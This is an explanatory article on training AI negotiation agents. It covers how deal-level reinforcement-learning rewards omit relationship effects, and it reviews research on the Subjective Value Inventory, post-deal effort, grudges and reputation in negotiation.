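# Training AI negotiators to value lasting relationships over single-deal wins

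## What does an AI negotiator do, and what does the score of one deal leave out?

An AI negotiator is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that bargains over a price, a contract or a purchase. It acts for a principal, the person or firm that gives it goals and limits, and bargains with a counterpart, either a human or another AI agent. The two sides exchange offers and messages until they agree or one of them walks away. Developers mostly train and score these agents on the terms of a single deal. But firms often buy from the same suppliers for years, and a supplier that feels cheated in one negotiation may be harder to deal with in the next. Researchers have long studied such after-effects among human negotiators, but it is still an open question whether the training of AI agents should take them into account, and how.

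### From instructions to a deal

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, haggle over one item. That model is long out of date, but later experiments use the same basic setup. The seller's instructions gave it a role, a goal (the highest possible price) and a minimum it must never go below. The buyer's instructions gave it a role, the goal of the lowest possible price and a maximum. On each turn, an agent wrote out a strategy, which the software removed before passing on the rest of the message, and then made one of five moves: offer, counteroffer, reject, accept or end the conversation. In one run, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500, while the buyer went from $1,000 to $1,050. The seller could have accepted $1,050, which was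 above its minimum, but it asked for $1,200, giving as its reason that a higher price might be possible. The two eventually reached a deal.

Agents do not always keep to their limits. In early versions of the experiment, they sometimes treated the minimum price as a target, and Deng and colleagues had to repeat in the instructions that the minimum was absolute. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

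In practice, a principal may give an agent few instructions. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market among 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and in what style they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals without human sign-off. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the goods were real belongings that changed hands afterwards. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on employees' behalf after a chat of about five minutes. Each agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they acted for.

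### Where AI negotiators work

Supplier contracts are the main commercial use so far. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms that run AI negotiators at scale on binding supplier deals. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the client sets the rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside them goes to a human team.

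AI negotiators are appealing partly because they take on deals that firms rarely negotiated before. Vladimir Keil, head of the procurement start-up Lio, said in an interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* that large firms rarely haggled over purchases under $50,000, because they lacked the staff. Lio's customers begin by approving each round of the agent's proposals, and later let it bargain alone over larger sums. Keil is selling the product, so his account is better evidence of where firms try such agents than of how well the agents negotiate.

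Economists expect the practice to spread to consumer markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents that search, negotiate and transact directly in digital marketplaces on people's behalf. Project Deal gives some idea of what a shopper might notice. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some participants its stronger model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

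### Dividing a surplus, and enlarging it

The concepts used to score a deal come from research on human bargaining. Tsay and Bazerman (2009), in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, credit the basic analytic structure of modern negotiation courses to Howard Raiffa's 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. Raiffa wrote it to advise negotiators who face real, fallible people.

Suppose a buyer needs a quarterly delivery and could get it elsewhere for 200. That fallback is the buyer's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It sets the buyer's reservation value, the worst price it would accept from this supplier, at 200. The delivery costs the supplier 100, which it saves if there is no deal, so its reservation value is 100. The gap between the two reservation values, also 100, is the surplus. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. At 130,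 the buyer gains 70 and the supplier 30; at 145, the buyer gains 55 and the supplier 45.

When price is the only issue, the negotiation is distributive, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Adding a second issue can let both sides gain. Suppose the supplier is short of cash, so being paid within ten days instead of sixty would be worth 12 to it and cost the buyer 4. If the buyer agrees to pay early and the supplier cuts the price from 145 to 137 in return, each gains 4.

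| Agreed terms | Buyer gains | Supplier gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 130 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Price 145 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Price 137, early payment | 59 | 49 | 108 |

Negotiation that looks for such gains is called integrative, and trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another is called logrolling. People often miss these trades. Tsay and Bazerman describe a tendency to assume that the total value being negotiated is fixed, which researchers call the "mythical fixed-pie".

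Recent training environments for AI agents contain both kinds of issue. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) simulates sales in which a contract has seven to ten terms. The parties want opposite things on three to five of them, and each side draws its own preferred level on the rest. Each side also has a private weight for every term, so an agent can give way on terms with low weights and hold firm on terms with high ones.

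### How a price becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model negotiates many times against a simulated counterpart, without being shown a correct negotiation. A formula gives each result a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. In the variant that most of these studies use, the model attempts the same negotiation several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

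Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with a formula that fits the delivery example directly:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

With a buyer's budget of 200 and a supplier's cost of 100, a price of 130 earns (200 − 130)/100 = 0.70 and a price of 145 earns 0.55. If those were the only two attempts in a group, the average would be 0.625, and the algorithm would make the model more likely to write what led to 130 and less likely to write what led to 145. Ending without a deal earns 0, and an offer above the budget or a badly formatted message earns −1. When the supplier's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any deal the buyer could close has a negative reward, so walking away is best. The buyer never sees the supplier's cost, and the formula can use it only because the experimenters set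 it.

This is a deal-level reward, which a trainer computes only from the terms of one agreement, and it changes behaviour a great deal. Before training, Liu and colleagues' model tended to open close to its budget. It reached a deal in 73% of test negotiations and captured 24% of the surplus in those deals. After training, it reached a deal in 92% and captured 84%. Its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, a much larger model without this training. During training, the model's opening offers fell until sellers began to walk away, then rose a little, then fell again as it got better at keeping sellers in the conversation. With a $56 budget for a cosmetics product, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and closed at $30.

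Others use similar formulas. Tabacof and Joglekar reward their seller according to where the contract falls between its worst and best possible terms, with a penalty of 0.3 for no deal and small deductions for malformed or drawn-out negotiations. *Learning to Sell* (2026), which studies a seller with several products and buyers, bases the reward on the seller's surplus, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) ties it to "objective economic outcomes". Benchmarks also use formulas. *PieArena* (2026), for example, scores business-school cases by fixed formulas and finds that frontier language agents negotiate at the level of MBA students.

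There are good reasons to reward an agent for the price it gets. A price is exact and easy to check, while a reward for good manners or sensible concessions would need a judge, and the agent would learn that judge's theory of negotiation. Deal-level rewards also correct untrained models' tendency to agree too readily, which several of these studies found. A principal can reasonably object when its agent gives away three quarters of the surplus.

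### What 0.70 does not record

The reward of 0.70 is based on the delivery being worth 200 to the buyer, which is true only if the supplier delivers on time and in good order. The supplier decides how hard to try after the price is settled, and one that makes a profit of 30 instead of 45 may put the buyer's order behind someone else's. Keil gives an extreme case from large engineering projects, where the purchasing system records what a part cost, but one part that comes two weeks late can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

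The supplier also decides whether to come back. It may decline to quote next quarter, or open higher because it remembers the last round. It may keep quiet about a coming shortage or a cheaper grade that would serve just as well. This silence can reduce the surplus itself, since logrolling depends on each side learning what the other cares about, and a wary supplier has less reason to say that it is short of cash. The supplier may also warn others, who then pad their prices for a buyer they have never met.

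None of this can happen in the training environments above. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the negotiation ends and the agent receives its reward at the deal, the walkaway or the turn limit. Tabacof and Joglekar's buyer is a fixed model with no reward of its own. Neither counterpart can botch a delivery or remember next quarter how it was treated, so an agent could train on millions of such negotiations without ever facing a consequence for treating someone badly.

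Commercial scorecards can have the same gap. According to an older Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum reported average savings of 3% from Walmart's negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once. In the same report, roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. That preference might matter for later dealings, but the savings figure doesn't measure it.

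Research on human negotiators went through a similar correction. According to Tsay and Bazerman, critics in the 1990s objected that the decision-based approach to negotiation was too narrow and missed its social side, and researchers then returned to studying relationships. Counterparts care how a surplus is split. In one experiment Tsay and Bazerman cite, people preferred seven dollars for each side to eight for themselves and ten for the other party. Raiffa's framework allows for such concerns, since it calls for negotiators to pursue their objectives well but doesn't specify the objectives. A principal may well want more than a low price. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler, because he was dealing with his coworkers.

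The deal-level reward can still be right. It ranks a price of 130 above one of 145 because the buyer keeps 15 more. If the supplier's reaction to the lower price eventually costs the buyer less than 15, that ranking is correct, and for a bicycle sold to a stranger the reaction may cost nothing. If it costs more than 15, training pushes the agent towards the worse deal. The score omits the counterpart's later effort, candour, word of mouth and willingness to return. The first question is how much these are worth and how far they depend on how the negotiation went and on its subjective value, which MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* defines as negotiators' feelings about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. The second is how to reward an agent for them when, unlike a price, they appear late or never in the record of the deal.

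## How is the relationship left by a negotiation measured?

To find out how a negotiation affected the relationship, a researcher has to ask the people involved or watch what they do afterwards. For a long time, negotiation researchers rarely did either. Only 16% of studies from 1993 to 2002 measured how the negotiators saw or felt about the result, and researchers had no agreed way to measure this, so findings were hard to compare. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) introduced the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI), a 16-question survey, to provide a standard measure of subjective value.

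### Building the questionnaire

In the first of four studies, Curhan and colleagues asked 103 people to recall two negotiations from the past year, one personal and one in business, and to list everything that had mattered to them in each. The participants were 43 MIT undergraduates, 32 people who had answered advertisements around Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators. They listed four or five things per negotiation on average and rated the importance of each from 1 to 7. Coders sorted the answers into 20 categories, from money and delivery times to respect, trust, saving face and religious concerns.

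The terms of the agreement were the most common answer, making up nearly half of the total. Yet half of the participants listed no terms at all, and those who did rated them about as important as everything else (5.38 against 5.31 in business negotiations). Professional negotiators mentioned trust in 16.4% of their entries, compared with 4.7% for students. People may not value what they say they value, which Curhan and colleagues regard as the biggest limitation of their work. For example, some may have listed trust because it sounds better than money.

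The researchers next looked at which of the 20 categories belonged together. Fifteen members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, including professors, mediation trainers and consultants, each sorted 40 index cards, two for every category, into as many piles as they liked. The researchers measured the distance between two cards by counting how many of the fifteen people had put them in different piles. A cluster analysis, which groups items that are close together, then produced four groups: feelings about the instrumental outcome (the terms of the deal), the self, the process and the relationship. Process and relationship were close to each other, within a larger group that the researchers named rapport.

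To build the questionnaire, Curhan and colleagues wrote 66 questions and had 141 business students at Berkeley answer them about a recent negotiation. They kept four questions for each factor and tested these 16 on 272 business students at UCLA, half of whom answered about a salary exercise from class and half about a real negotiation. A model with separate factors fitted the answers clearly better than one in which all 16 questions measured a single general feeling of satisfaction.

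The table gives one of the four questions for each factor. Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent the answers to those four questions are with each other. The last column comes from the fourth study, in which students earned points for the terms they negotiated.

| Factor | Sample question | Reliability | Correlation with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental outcome | Did you feel that you "lost"? | 0.86 | 0.25 |
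| Self | Did you behave according to your own principles? | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| Process | Did your counterpart listen to your concerns? | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 7. On two questions, about having lost and about losing face, a higher answer is worse, so the researcher subtracts it from 8. Each factor's score is the average of its four answers, and the total is the average of all 16. Suppose a supplier answers 5, 4, 3 and 6 to the questions about the terms, where the 3 is for having lost. Its instrumental score is (5 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 5. A classroom version of the form, in Curhan and Elfenbein's *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)*, uses a scale from 1 to 5, so anyone comparing scores needs to check which version produced them.

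The total gives every question equal weight, so a supplier's pride counts as much as its trust in the buyer. A principal who mainly wants the supplier back next quarter might prefer to look only at the rapport questions. Separating process from relationship is less useful because the two scores correlate at 0.83, close to the highest correlation one could expect given their reliabilities, which is about 0.86 (the square root of 0.85 × 0.88). People who felt heard nearly always reported a good relationship. Curhan and colleagues kept the two scores separate for theoretical reasons.

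### Why feelings about the terms differ from the terms

The fourth study tested whether the SVI measures anything useful. At MIT, 104 master's students negotiated in random pairs over the transfer of recycling equipment between two firms. Some issues were distributive, some were integrative, and on the rest both sides wanted the same thing. Curhan and colleagues compared each student's points with those of others in the same role.

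Only the instrumental factor, which measures how students felt about their terms, had a statistically significant correlation with the points. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, so the points accounted for about 6% of the variation in that factor.

A negotiator rarely learns the best deal the other side would have accepted, so they judge a result by what they had expected or by what other people got. In the delivery example, a supplier that expected 120 may be pleased with 130, while one that hoped for 170 may be disappointed with 145. The students' answers fit this. Their instrumental scores correlated at 0.76 with how much better or worse the deal was than they had expected, although some of that correlation may come from asking both questions in the same sitting. Two of the four instrumental questions also go beyond the respondent's own gain. One asks about the balance between the two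 sides' outcomes, and the other asks whether the terms fit standards such as industry practice.

Feelings and terms can even move in opposite directions. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who concentrated on an ambitious target got better terms but were less satisfied with them. A buyer therefore can't infer how content its supplier is from how generous the price was, or the reverse.

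### Choosing a partner again

Weeks after the exercise, the students rated their counterparts from three class negotiations as possible teammates for a contest against another team. The instructor used these ratings to form the teams, and the contest counted towards the students' grades. Students who had reported higher subjective value after the equipment deal rated that counterpart higher. A rise of one standard deviation in subjective value went with a rise of 0.42 standard deviations in the rating, while the same rise in points earned went with a rise of only 0.05. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports the same pattern in a later two-round experiment, which measured people's wish to negotiate again with the same counterpart.

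The teammate result is good evidence for the SVI because the students had something to lose by choosing badly. The effect is modest, however, as both sides' feelings and points together explained 15% of the variation in the ratings. A student choosing a teammate is also in a different position from a supplier deciding whether to quote. Weak evidence, short of the usual threshold for significance, suggested that students avoided counterparts who had come away pleased. Curhan and colleagues suggest that the pleasure may have come across as gloating.

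The students' own experience of the deal predicted whom they chose. To predict whether a supplier will come back, a buyer therefore needs the supplier's answers to the questionnaire, because its own agent's view of the negotiation is a poor substitute.

### Watching what the counterpart does

A supplier that wants the next contract may answer politely rather than frankly, and a busy one may ignore the form. The alternative is to look at behaviour, much of which firms already record.

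One measure is whether a supplier returns to the same partner or renews a contract, since that choice has money at stake. But the choice depends on the supplier's best alternative to a deal (its BATNA) as well as how it feels about the partner. A supplier with no other customers will come back even if it is resentful, and a happy one may decline because its factory is full. Renewals are also infrequent. A quarterly contract is renewed at most four times a year, and an agent may negotiate hundreds of other deals before the first renewal.

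Asking people whether they would return is faster, but the answers may do little to distinguish a good negotiator from an average one. *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, 2026) analysed over 2,000 ratings by 231 MBA students who negotiated with different partners over ten weeks. The students said they would work again with 91.9% of the men and 94.4% of the women. Even when nearly everyone says yes, the question can still identify a disastrous negotiator.

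The effort the other side makes after signing comes closest to measuring what a single deal's score leaves out. *Embracing Complexity* (Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, 2023), a review of negotiation research, describes work by Hart and Schweitzer in which aggressive tactics made the other side less motivated to meet its obligations after the deal. Its examples are babysitters, cleaners and new employees, whose work no contract can fully specify. Effort can vary less when a supplier sells a standard part that the buyer inspects on arrival. Low effort is hard to tell from bad luck. A storm may have caused a late delivery, and the buyer usually can't see whether the supplier's other customers got theirs on time. Delivery records also don't show how candid the supplier is.

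Complaints are easy to count and arrive early, but a low count is hard to interpret without knowing which suppliers stayed. A supplier that has given up on a buyer may leave without complaining, and one that does complain may do so because it expects the buyer to listen.

No measure is good enough for a principal to rely on alone. A questionnaire gives a quick reading after every deal, and the slower records can show whether high scores go with suppliers who return and deliver.

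### Does the score belong to the negotiator or to the pairing?

Even an honest score raises a problem for training, because a reward has to credit the agent for what the agent did. A supplier's rating reflects several things at once:

score = overall average + rater + negotiator + pairing

The rater term is the supplier's tendency to be pleased or displeased with everyone. The negotiator term, which the reward should capture, is the agent's tendency to leave its counterparts satisfied or dissatisfied. The pairing term is whatever is specific to that supplier and agent. Suppose supplier A gives an agent 4 and supplier B gives it 5.5. If A usually gives 3.5 and B usually gives 6, the agent did better with A.

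Researchers separate these terms with round-robin designs, in which each member of a group negotiates with every other member. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023), in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, used this design with groups of four and coded each person's behaviour. Negotiators behaved similarly with different partners, which suggests there is a stable style to reward. But the researchers also found moderate consistency in counterparts' behaviour, and the two people in a negotiation tended to behave alike, so when both are friendly, it can be hard to tell who started it.

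The pairing term is the hardest to estimate because the same two people have to negotiate more than once, and their first meeting affects the second. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using twins as stand-ins for each other. According to WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018), a university news report, they recruited 124 pairs at a twins festival in Ohio. The participants haggled over fictional used furniture for cash prizes of $1 to $20. While one twin bargained with a counterpart in one tent, the other twin bargained with that counterpart's twin in a second tent.

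Who was paired with whom explained more of the variation in economic outcomes than individual differences did. For subjective outcomes, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing. So the price from one deal may reflect the match more than the negotiator, and feelings are steadier than prices. That helps in scoring agents on goodwill, but only up to a point, because some people are happy with almost any deal and a difference in satisfaction can therefore come from the rater.

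Other evidence suggests that negotiators do differ in how they leave people feeling. Boothby and colleagues report two studies in which emotionally intelligent negotiators earned no more than others, but their partners trusted them more and were keener to work with them again. Townsend and colleagues studied 1,030 pairs who bargained anonymously over campfire supplies by online chat. Partners liked the women slightly more than the men, even when the points were equal, and outside readers couldn't tell from the chats who was a woman. The difference apparently came from something in the messages themselves, which matters for AI agents that negotiate in text. But Boothby and colleagues also describe a study in which impressions depended on the match between negotiators, with pairs who had similar levels of extraversion and agreeableness forming better impressions of each other.

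Developers of AI agents can reset a simulated counterpart and have it negotiate again with no memory of the previous attempt, where Elfenbein and colleagues needed twins. A common training method compares several attempts at the same negotiation, which removes the rater term because a harsh rater is equally harsh on every attempt. The pairing term remains, so an agent may learn a manner that pleases one simulated supplier but irritates others. To avoid this, it needs to practise with many suppliers.

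A real supplier can't be reset to repeat a negotiation, so the nearest equivalent is to average an agent's scores across many suppliers. That average can mislead because people choose whom they deal with. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) lists this choice among the ways both sides' traits shape a negotiation. When suppliers who dislike an agent stop sending it quotes, their low scores drop out, so the average can rise while the agent is driving suppliers away.

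## Does goodwill from one deal pay off later?

A supplier that enjoyed the last negotiation may say it would gladly deal with the buyer again, but the buyer gains only if the supplier then agrees to better terms, works harder or returns. Some researchers look for such gains by measuring how people feel after a negotiation and checking whether those feelings predict later results. A correlation doesn't show that the feelings caused the results, because a skilled or cheerful person might report warm feelings and also do well later. Other researchers randomly assign participants to be treated well or badly, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the treatment. Most participants in the laboratory studies were students playing for small sums.

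### The second round

In their two-round study, Curhan and colleagues compared negotiators' subjective value after the first round with their economic results in the second. Those who felt better after round one earned more in round two, and the two sides' combined result was also higher. Both links held after controlling for first-round economic outcomes, which roughly means comparing people who had earned the same in round one. First-round earnings alone therefore don't explain the links.

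The study still can't show that the good feelings caused the later success, because the researchers only measured the feelings. A good listener might enjoy the first round and also find more trades in the second. Controlling for first-round earnings removes only part of this problem, since one negotiation's result is a poor measure of skill, as the twins study showed.

A higher combined result makes it possible for both sides to gain but doesn't guarantee it. The negotiator with the good feelings earned more, and when a buyer builds goodwill, that negotiator is the supplier. Suppose a price of 145 last quarter left the buyer with 55 and the supplier with 45. This quarter the contented supplier admits that it is short of cash, they trade early payment for a lower price, and the surplus grows from 100 to 108. If the supplier takes 49, the buyer gets 59 and is better off. If the supplier has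 also become more confident and takes 55, the buyer gets 53, less than last quarter.

Researchers disagree on whether good terms alone make people want to return. Curhan and colleagues found no link between what negotiators earned and their wish to face the same counterpart again. Reb (2008), in *The Influence of Past Negotiations on Negotiation Counterpart Preferences*, did find one among 76 undergraduates at a Southeast Asian university, who negotiated a job contract with eight issues. Wanting to negotiate with the same counterpart again had a correlation of 0.32 with points earned and 0.51 with liking the counterpart. When both were included in the same analysis, only liking remained statistically significant, which suggests that good terms work largely by making people like the counterpart who agreed to them. The students added up their own points just before they answered, which may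 have made the terms weigh more than usual.

Reb's later experiments raise a more serious problem for scoring an agent on goodwill. He varied how much room for agreement the two sides had. Negotiators with little room were less keen to meet the same counterpart again, even though the experimenter had caused the difficulty. The effect disappeared once they received relevant information about the situation. A buyer with a tight budget may therefore lose goodwill through no fault of its own, and may keep some by showing the supplier why it can't pay more.

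### A year into the job

Job offers allow a longer test, because the two sides go on working together. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people about their job-offer negotiations and again one year later. People who reported higher subjective value from the negotiation were later more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms of the offer had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes.

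Oddly, better terms didn't even make people happier with their pay. This may be because people judge a salary against what they expected or what colleagues earn, as participants in the earlier SVI research did with their deals. But a survey can also miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't show that salary is irrelevant.

The link with subjective value has its own weakness, since the same people supplied both sets of answers. Someone who tends to see things favourably would rate both the negotiation and the job highly. The employer could also explain the pattern, because a considerate firm may both negotiate politely and be a pleasant place to work. In addition, an employee's intention to leave doesn't cost the employer anything until the employee goes.

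Research on pressure tactics also suggests that how people are treated in a negotiation matters later. Vanderbilt University (2008) describes "exploding" job offers, such as one with a $15,000 signing bonus that shrinks each day the applicant hesitates. Vanderbilt University's *On the Wrong Foot* reports that MBAs who felt their job negotiations had been unjust were keener to leave their companies, and earlier research links that wish to actual departures. But people who are already unhappy at work may remember the negotiation more harshly. A second survey reduced this problem by asking 52 MBAs about pressure tactics right after they had settled their offers, but only 31 answered the follow-up six months later.

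In *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, Elfenbein and Curhan advise negotiators to care how their counterparts feel, because those feelings have objective consequences. This advice helps only if treating a counterpart differently changes what the counterpart does later, which a survey can't establish.

### Effort after the wage is settled

Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, used six experiments on work done after a wage agreement to test whether goodwill from a deal pays off later. They had reviewed five years of negotiation studies in five journals. About half involved a service or a job, but none of those examined whether the negotiation affected the work that followed.

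In the first experiment, each participant took a small job from an employer they met in an online chat. The employer was the researchers' assistant, who followed a script and supposedly had 500 points to spend. The assistant offered half of the participants 150 points and raised the offer to 200, 230 and finally 250 if they kept asking for more. The assistant told the other half that the wage was fixed at 250, so most people in both groups ended up with the same pay. Participants then had seven minutes to count how often the letter "e" appeared in strings of random letters, and could stop whenever they liked. Each correct answer earned the employer 5 points and the worker nothing, so all of the work was a favour to the employer.

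Participants who had negotiated did less of it. The other five experiments varied the task, the setting and the negotiation, and gave similar results:

| Participants | Work measured | Fixed wage | Negotiated wage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211, university laboratory | Letter strings counted correctly | 34.2 | 24.7 | 28% |
| 162, university laboratory | Words written in three short essays | 132.6 | 96.4 | 27% |
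| 259, online | Sliders placed correctly | 44.0 | 37.9 | 14% |
| 190, university laboratory, half of them face to face | Letter strings counted correctly | 26.4 | 21.5 | 19% |
| 188, university laboratory, three-issue contract | Letter strings counted correctly | 29.6 | 23.9 | 19% |
| 232, online | Items moved to a target | 40.7 | 31.0 | 24% |

The effects are small to moderate, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, relative to the large variation in how much people did. In the two online experiments, the difference between the groups became statistically significant only after Hart and Schweitzer adjusted for other factors, such as the wage people had expected. The agreement among all six experiments is more convincing than any one of them.

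In the first experiment, the missing 9.5 strings were worth 47.5 points to the employer, or 19% of the wage. Suppose an employer had bargained the wage down from 250 to 210 and effort had fallen by the same 9.5 strings. A deal-level reward would record a gain of 40 points, but the employer would be 7.5 points worse off.

Hart and Schweitzer argue that negotiators did less work because negotiating made them see the other side as an opponent. After the work, participants rated statements such as "I viewed the other participant as a competitor". In the first experiment, negotiators averaged 2.42 on this five-point conflict scale, and the others averaged 2.09. Each extra point of conflict was associated with about 12 fewer strings, so the 0.33-point gap accounts for about 4 of the 9.5 strings by which negotiators fell short. This is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect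 passes through an intermediate step. In the other experiments, perceived conflict accounted for half or more of the adjusted effect.

The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the drop in effort. The researchers randomly assigned people to negotiate or not, but they couldn't assign a level of conflict. Because they asked about conflict after the work, someone who had given up early might have justified it by describing the employer as a rival. One of the seven questions was how important it had been to help the other person, which comes close to measuring effort itself.

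The sixth experiment tested whether negotiators did less work simply because negotiating takes time and tires people out. Participants with a fixed wage wrote twice as many short essays beforehand, so they had spent longer in the study by the time the job began. They still did more work than the negotiators.

The fifth experiment suggests that a questionnaire may be a poor guide to later effort. Participants who negotiated over three issues, two of which allowed trades, felt better about the process and believed they had had more say than those who received a fixed contract, yet they worked less. Neither their feelings about the process nor those about the terms predicted effort once the analysis included the other measures. The researchers used only parts of the SVI, left out its relationship questions, and found that the two questions about the terms were only weakly correlated (0.21).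 Even so, a supplier may sincerely report that the buyer gave it a fair hearing and then put in less effort.

All six experiments compare negotiating with not negotiating, rather than hard bargaining with soft, so they don't show how much effort a buyer would save by conceding more. The manner of the negotiation may also explain part of the effect. In the fourth and sixth experiments, the negotiating employer began with "let's get this over with" and, if the participant held out, could tell them to take 250 or get nothing. In the fourth, the employer who offered a fixed wage asked what the participant had planned for the rest of the day.

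Other experiments give some evidence on how the manner of negotiating affects what follows. Hart and Schweitzer report a supplementary study in which friendly bargaining reduced the harm to motivation. They also review experiments in which people who had faced an angry negotiator were more likely to abandon the agreed deal for a competing offer. Both anger and exploding offers made people contribute less in a later game. These comparisons are more useful than the six main ones for an agent whose principal has already decided to negotiate.

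A real supplier may not react as strongly. The participants gained nothing from working well and had no future with the employer, so goodwill was almost their only reason to try. A supplier that wants the next order has a commercial reason to deliver on time even if it resents the price. Hart and Schweitzer accept that the effect may be weaker when people have their own incentive to perform.

### Settling the score

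A resentful supplier can also wait until the next negotiation to get even. People keep a rough balance of gains and losses with each partner, which psychologists call relational accounting. They remember this balance mostly as gratitude when they owe the partner something and anger when they think the partner owes them. The next deal gives them a chance to settle the balance.

Researchers tested this on 82 business undergraduates. They told each student that another student had divided $5 and given them either $2.60 or 10 cents, though a computer had chosen the amount. The students then made an opening demand in a job negotiation worth up to 5,200 points to them. When they expected to face the person who had supposedly divided the money, those given 10 cents demanded 4,564 points on average, compared with 4,034 for those given $2.60. When they expected to face someone else, the students given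 10 cents demanded no more than those given $2.60.

In a second experiment, 70 pairs negotiated a five-issue contract to the end. One member of each pair had first received either $2.60 or 5 cents. Among those who believed they were facing the same person again, the ones who had received 5 cents opened about 25% higher than the ones who had received $2.60. Their pairs' agreements were also worth less in total, about 13,600 points compared with 15,000. A grudge thus seems to have reduced the total value of the agreement as well as changing how the pair divided it.

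The experimenters then offered the same participants 200 more points, worth 20 cents, to break their agreements for a rival offer, which would leave the other side with only its fallback. Eleven of the 15 people with a grievance accepted, but even among those who had been treated generously, 9 of 19 did. The difference wasn't statistically significant with so few pairs.

Each group compared had fewer than 25 people, and the researchers often used one-tailed tests, which detect only differences in the predicted direction. In stricter two-tailed tests, the higher opening demands in the second experiment remain statistically significant, but the difference in total value does not. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people bargain harder against someone who treated them badly than that kindness increases total value.

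Larger experiments support the idea that a bad history makes agreement harder. *Conflicting Histories Harm Negotiations, Researchers Say* (Rea, 2015) describes two experiments by Linda Dezső, George Loewenstein and colleagues, with 392 participants in all. Pairs answered trivia questions and earned money for their combined score. In the first experiment, some pairs split the earnings equally, while in others the person with more correct answers received everything. The pairs then earned more money together and had to negotiate how to divide it. Pairs in which one person had received everything failed to agree about three times as often as pairs that had split equally.

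The second experiment paired each loser from the first stage with a winner, but only some pairs had played together before. Those pairs failed to reach a deal much more often than pairs of strangers with similar experiences. Yet the experimenters had set the rule that gave the winners the money, so the winners hadn't bargained hard or cheated anyone. Losers tended to think they were owed something, while winners tended to think the past was irrelevant. A buyer that did well last quarter may therefore not realise that its supplier expects compensation.

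A bad negotiation can also harm later ones with different people. O'Connor, Arnold and Burris (2005) found that people who had failed to reach a deal in one negotiation were more likely to fail in the next, or to reach a poorer deal, even if they had changed partners. The bad experience can evidently affect how someone approaches negotiation in general. A supplier may therefore be defensive with a buyer because of what another customer did, not because of anything the buyer's own agent did.

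### Reputation before the first meeting

A supplier may also hear about a buyer from others. Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, tested the effect of such reputations by randomly pairing relative novices with more experienced negotiators and having them bargain by email. They told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive negotiation. The researchers invented this reputation, so the two groups of experienced negotiators differed only in what the novices believed about them.

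Novices who had heard the warning judged their counterparts' intentions more harshly. They used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for finding joint gains, and the two sides' combined result was lower. The experts also lost their advantage, winning more for themselves than the novices did only when they didn't have the reputation.

This is causal evidence that a tough reputation can lose a negotiator money when the two sides could trade concessions across issues. When price is the only issue, there are no such trades to lose, and a tough reputation might help by lowering what the other side hopes to get. Hart and Schweitzer cite older work that links a strict reputation with better terms in one-off negotiations.

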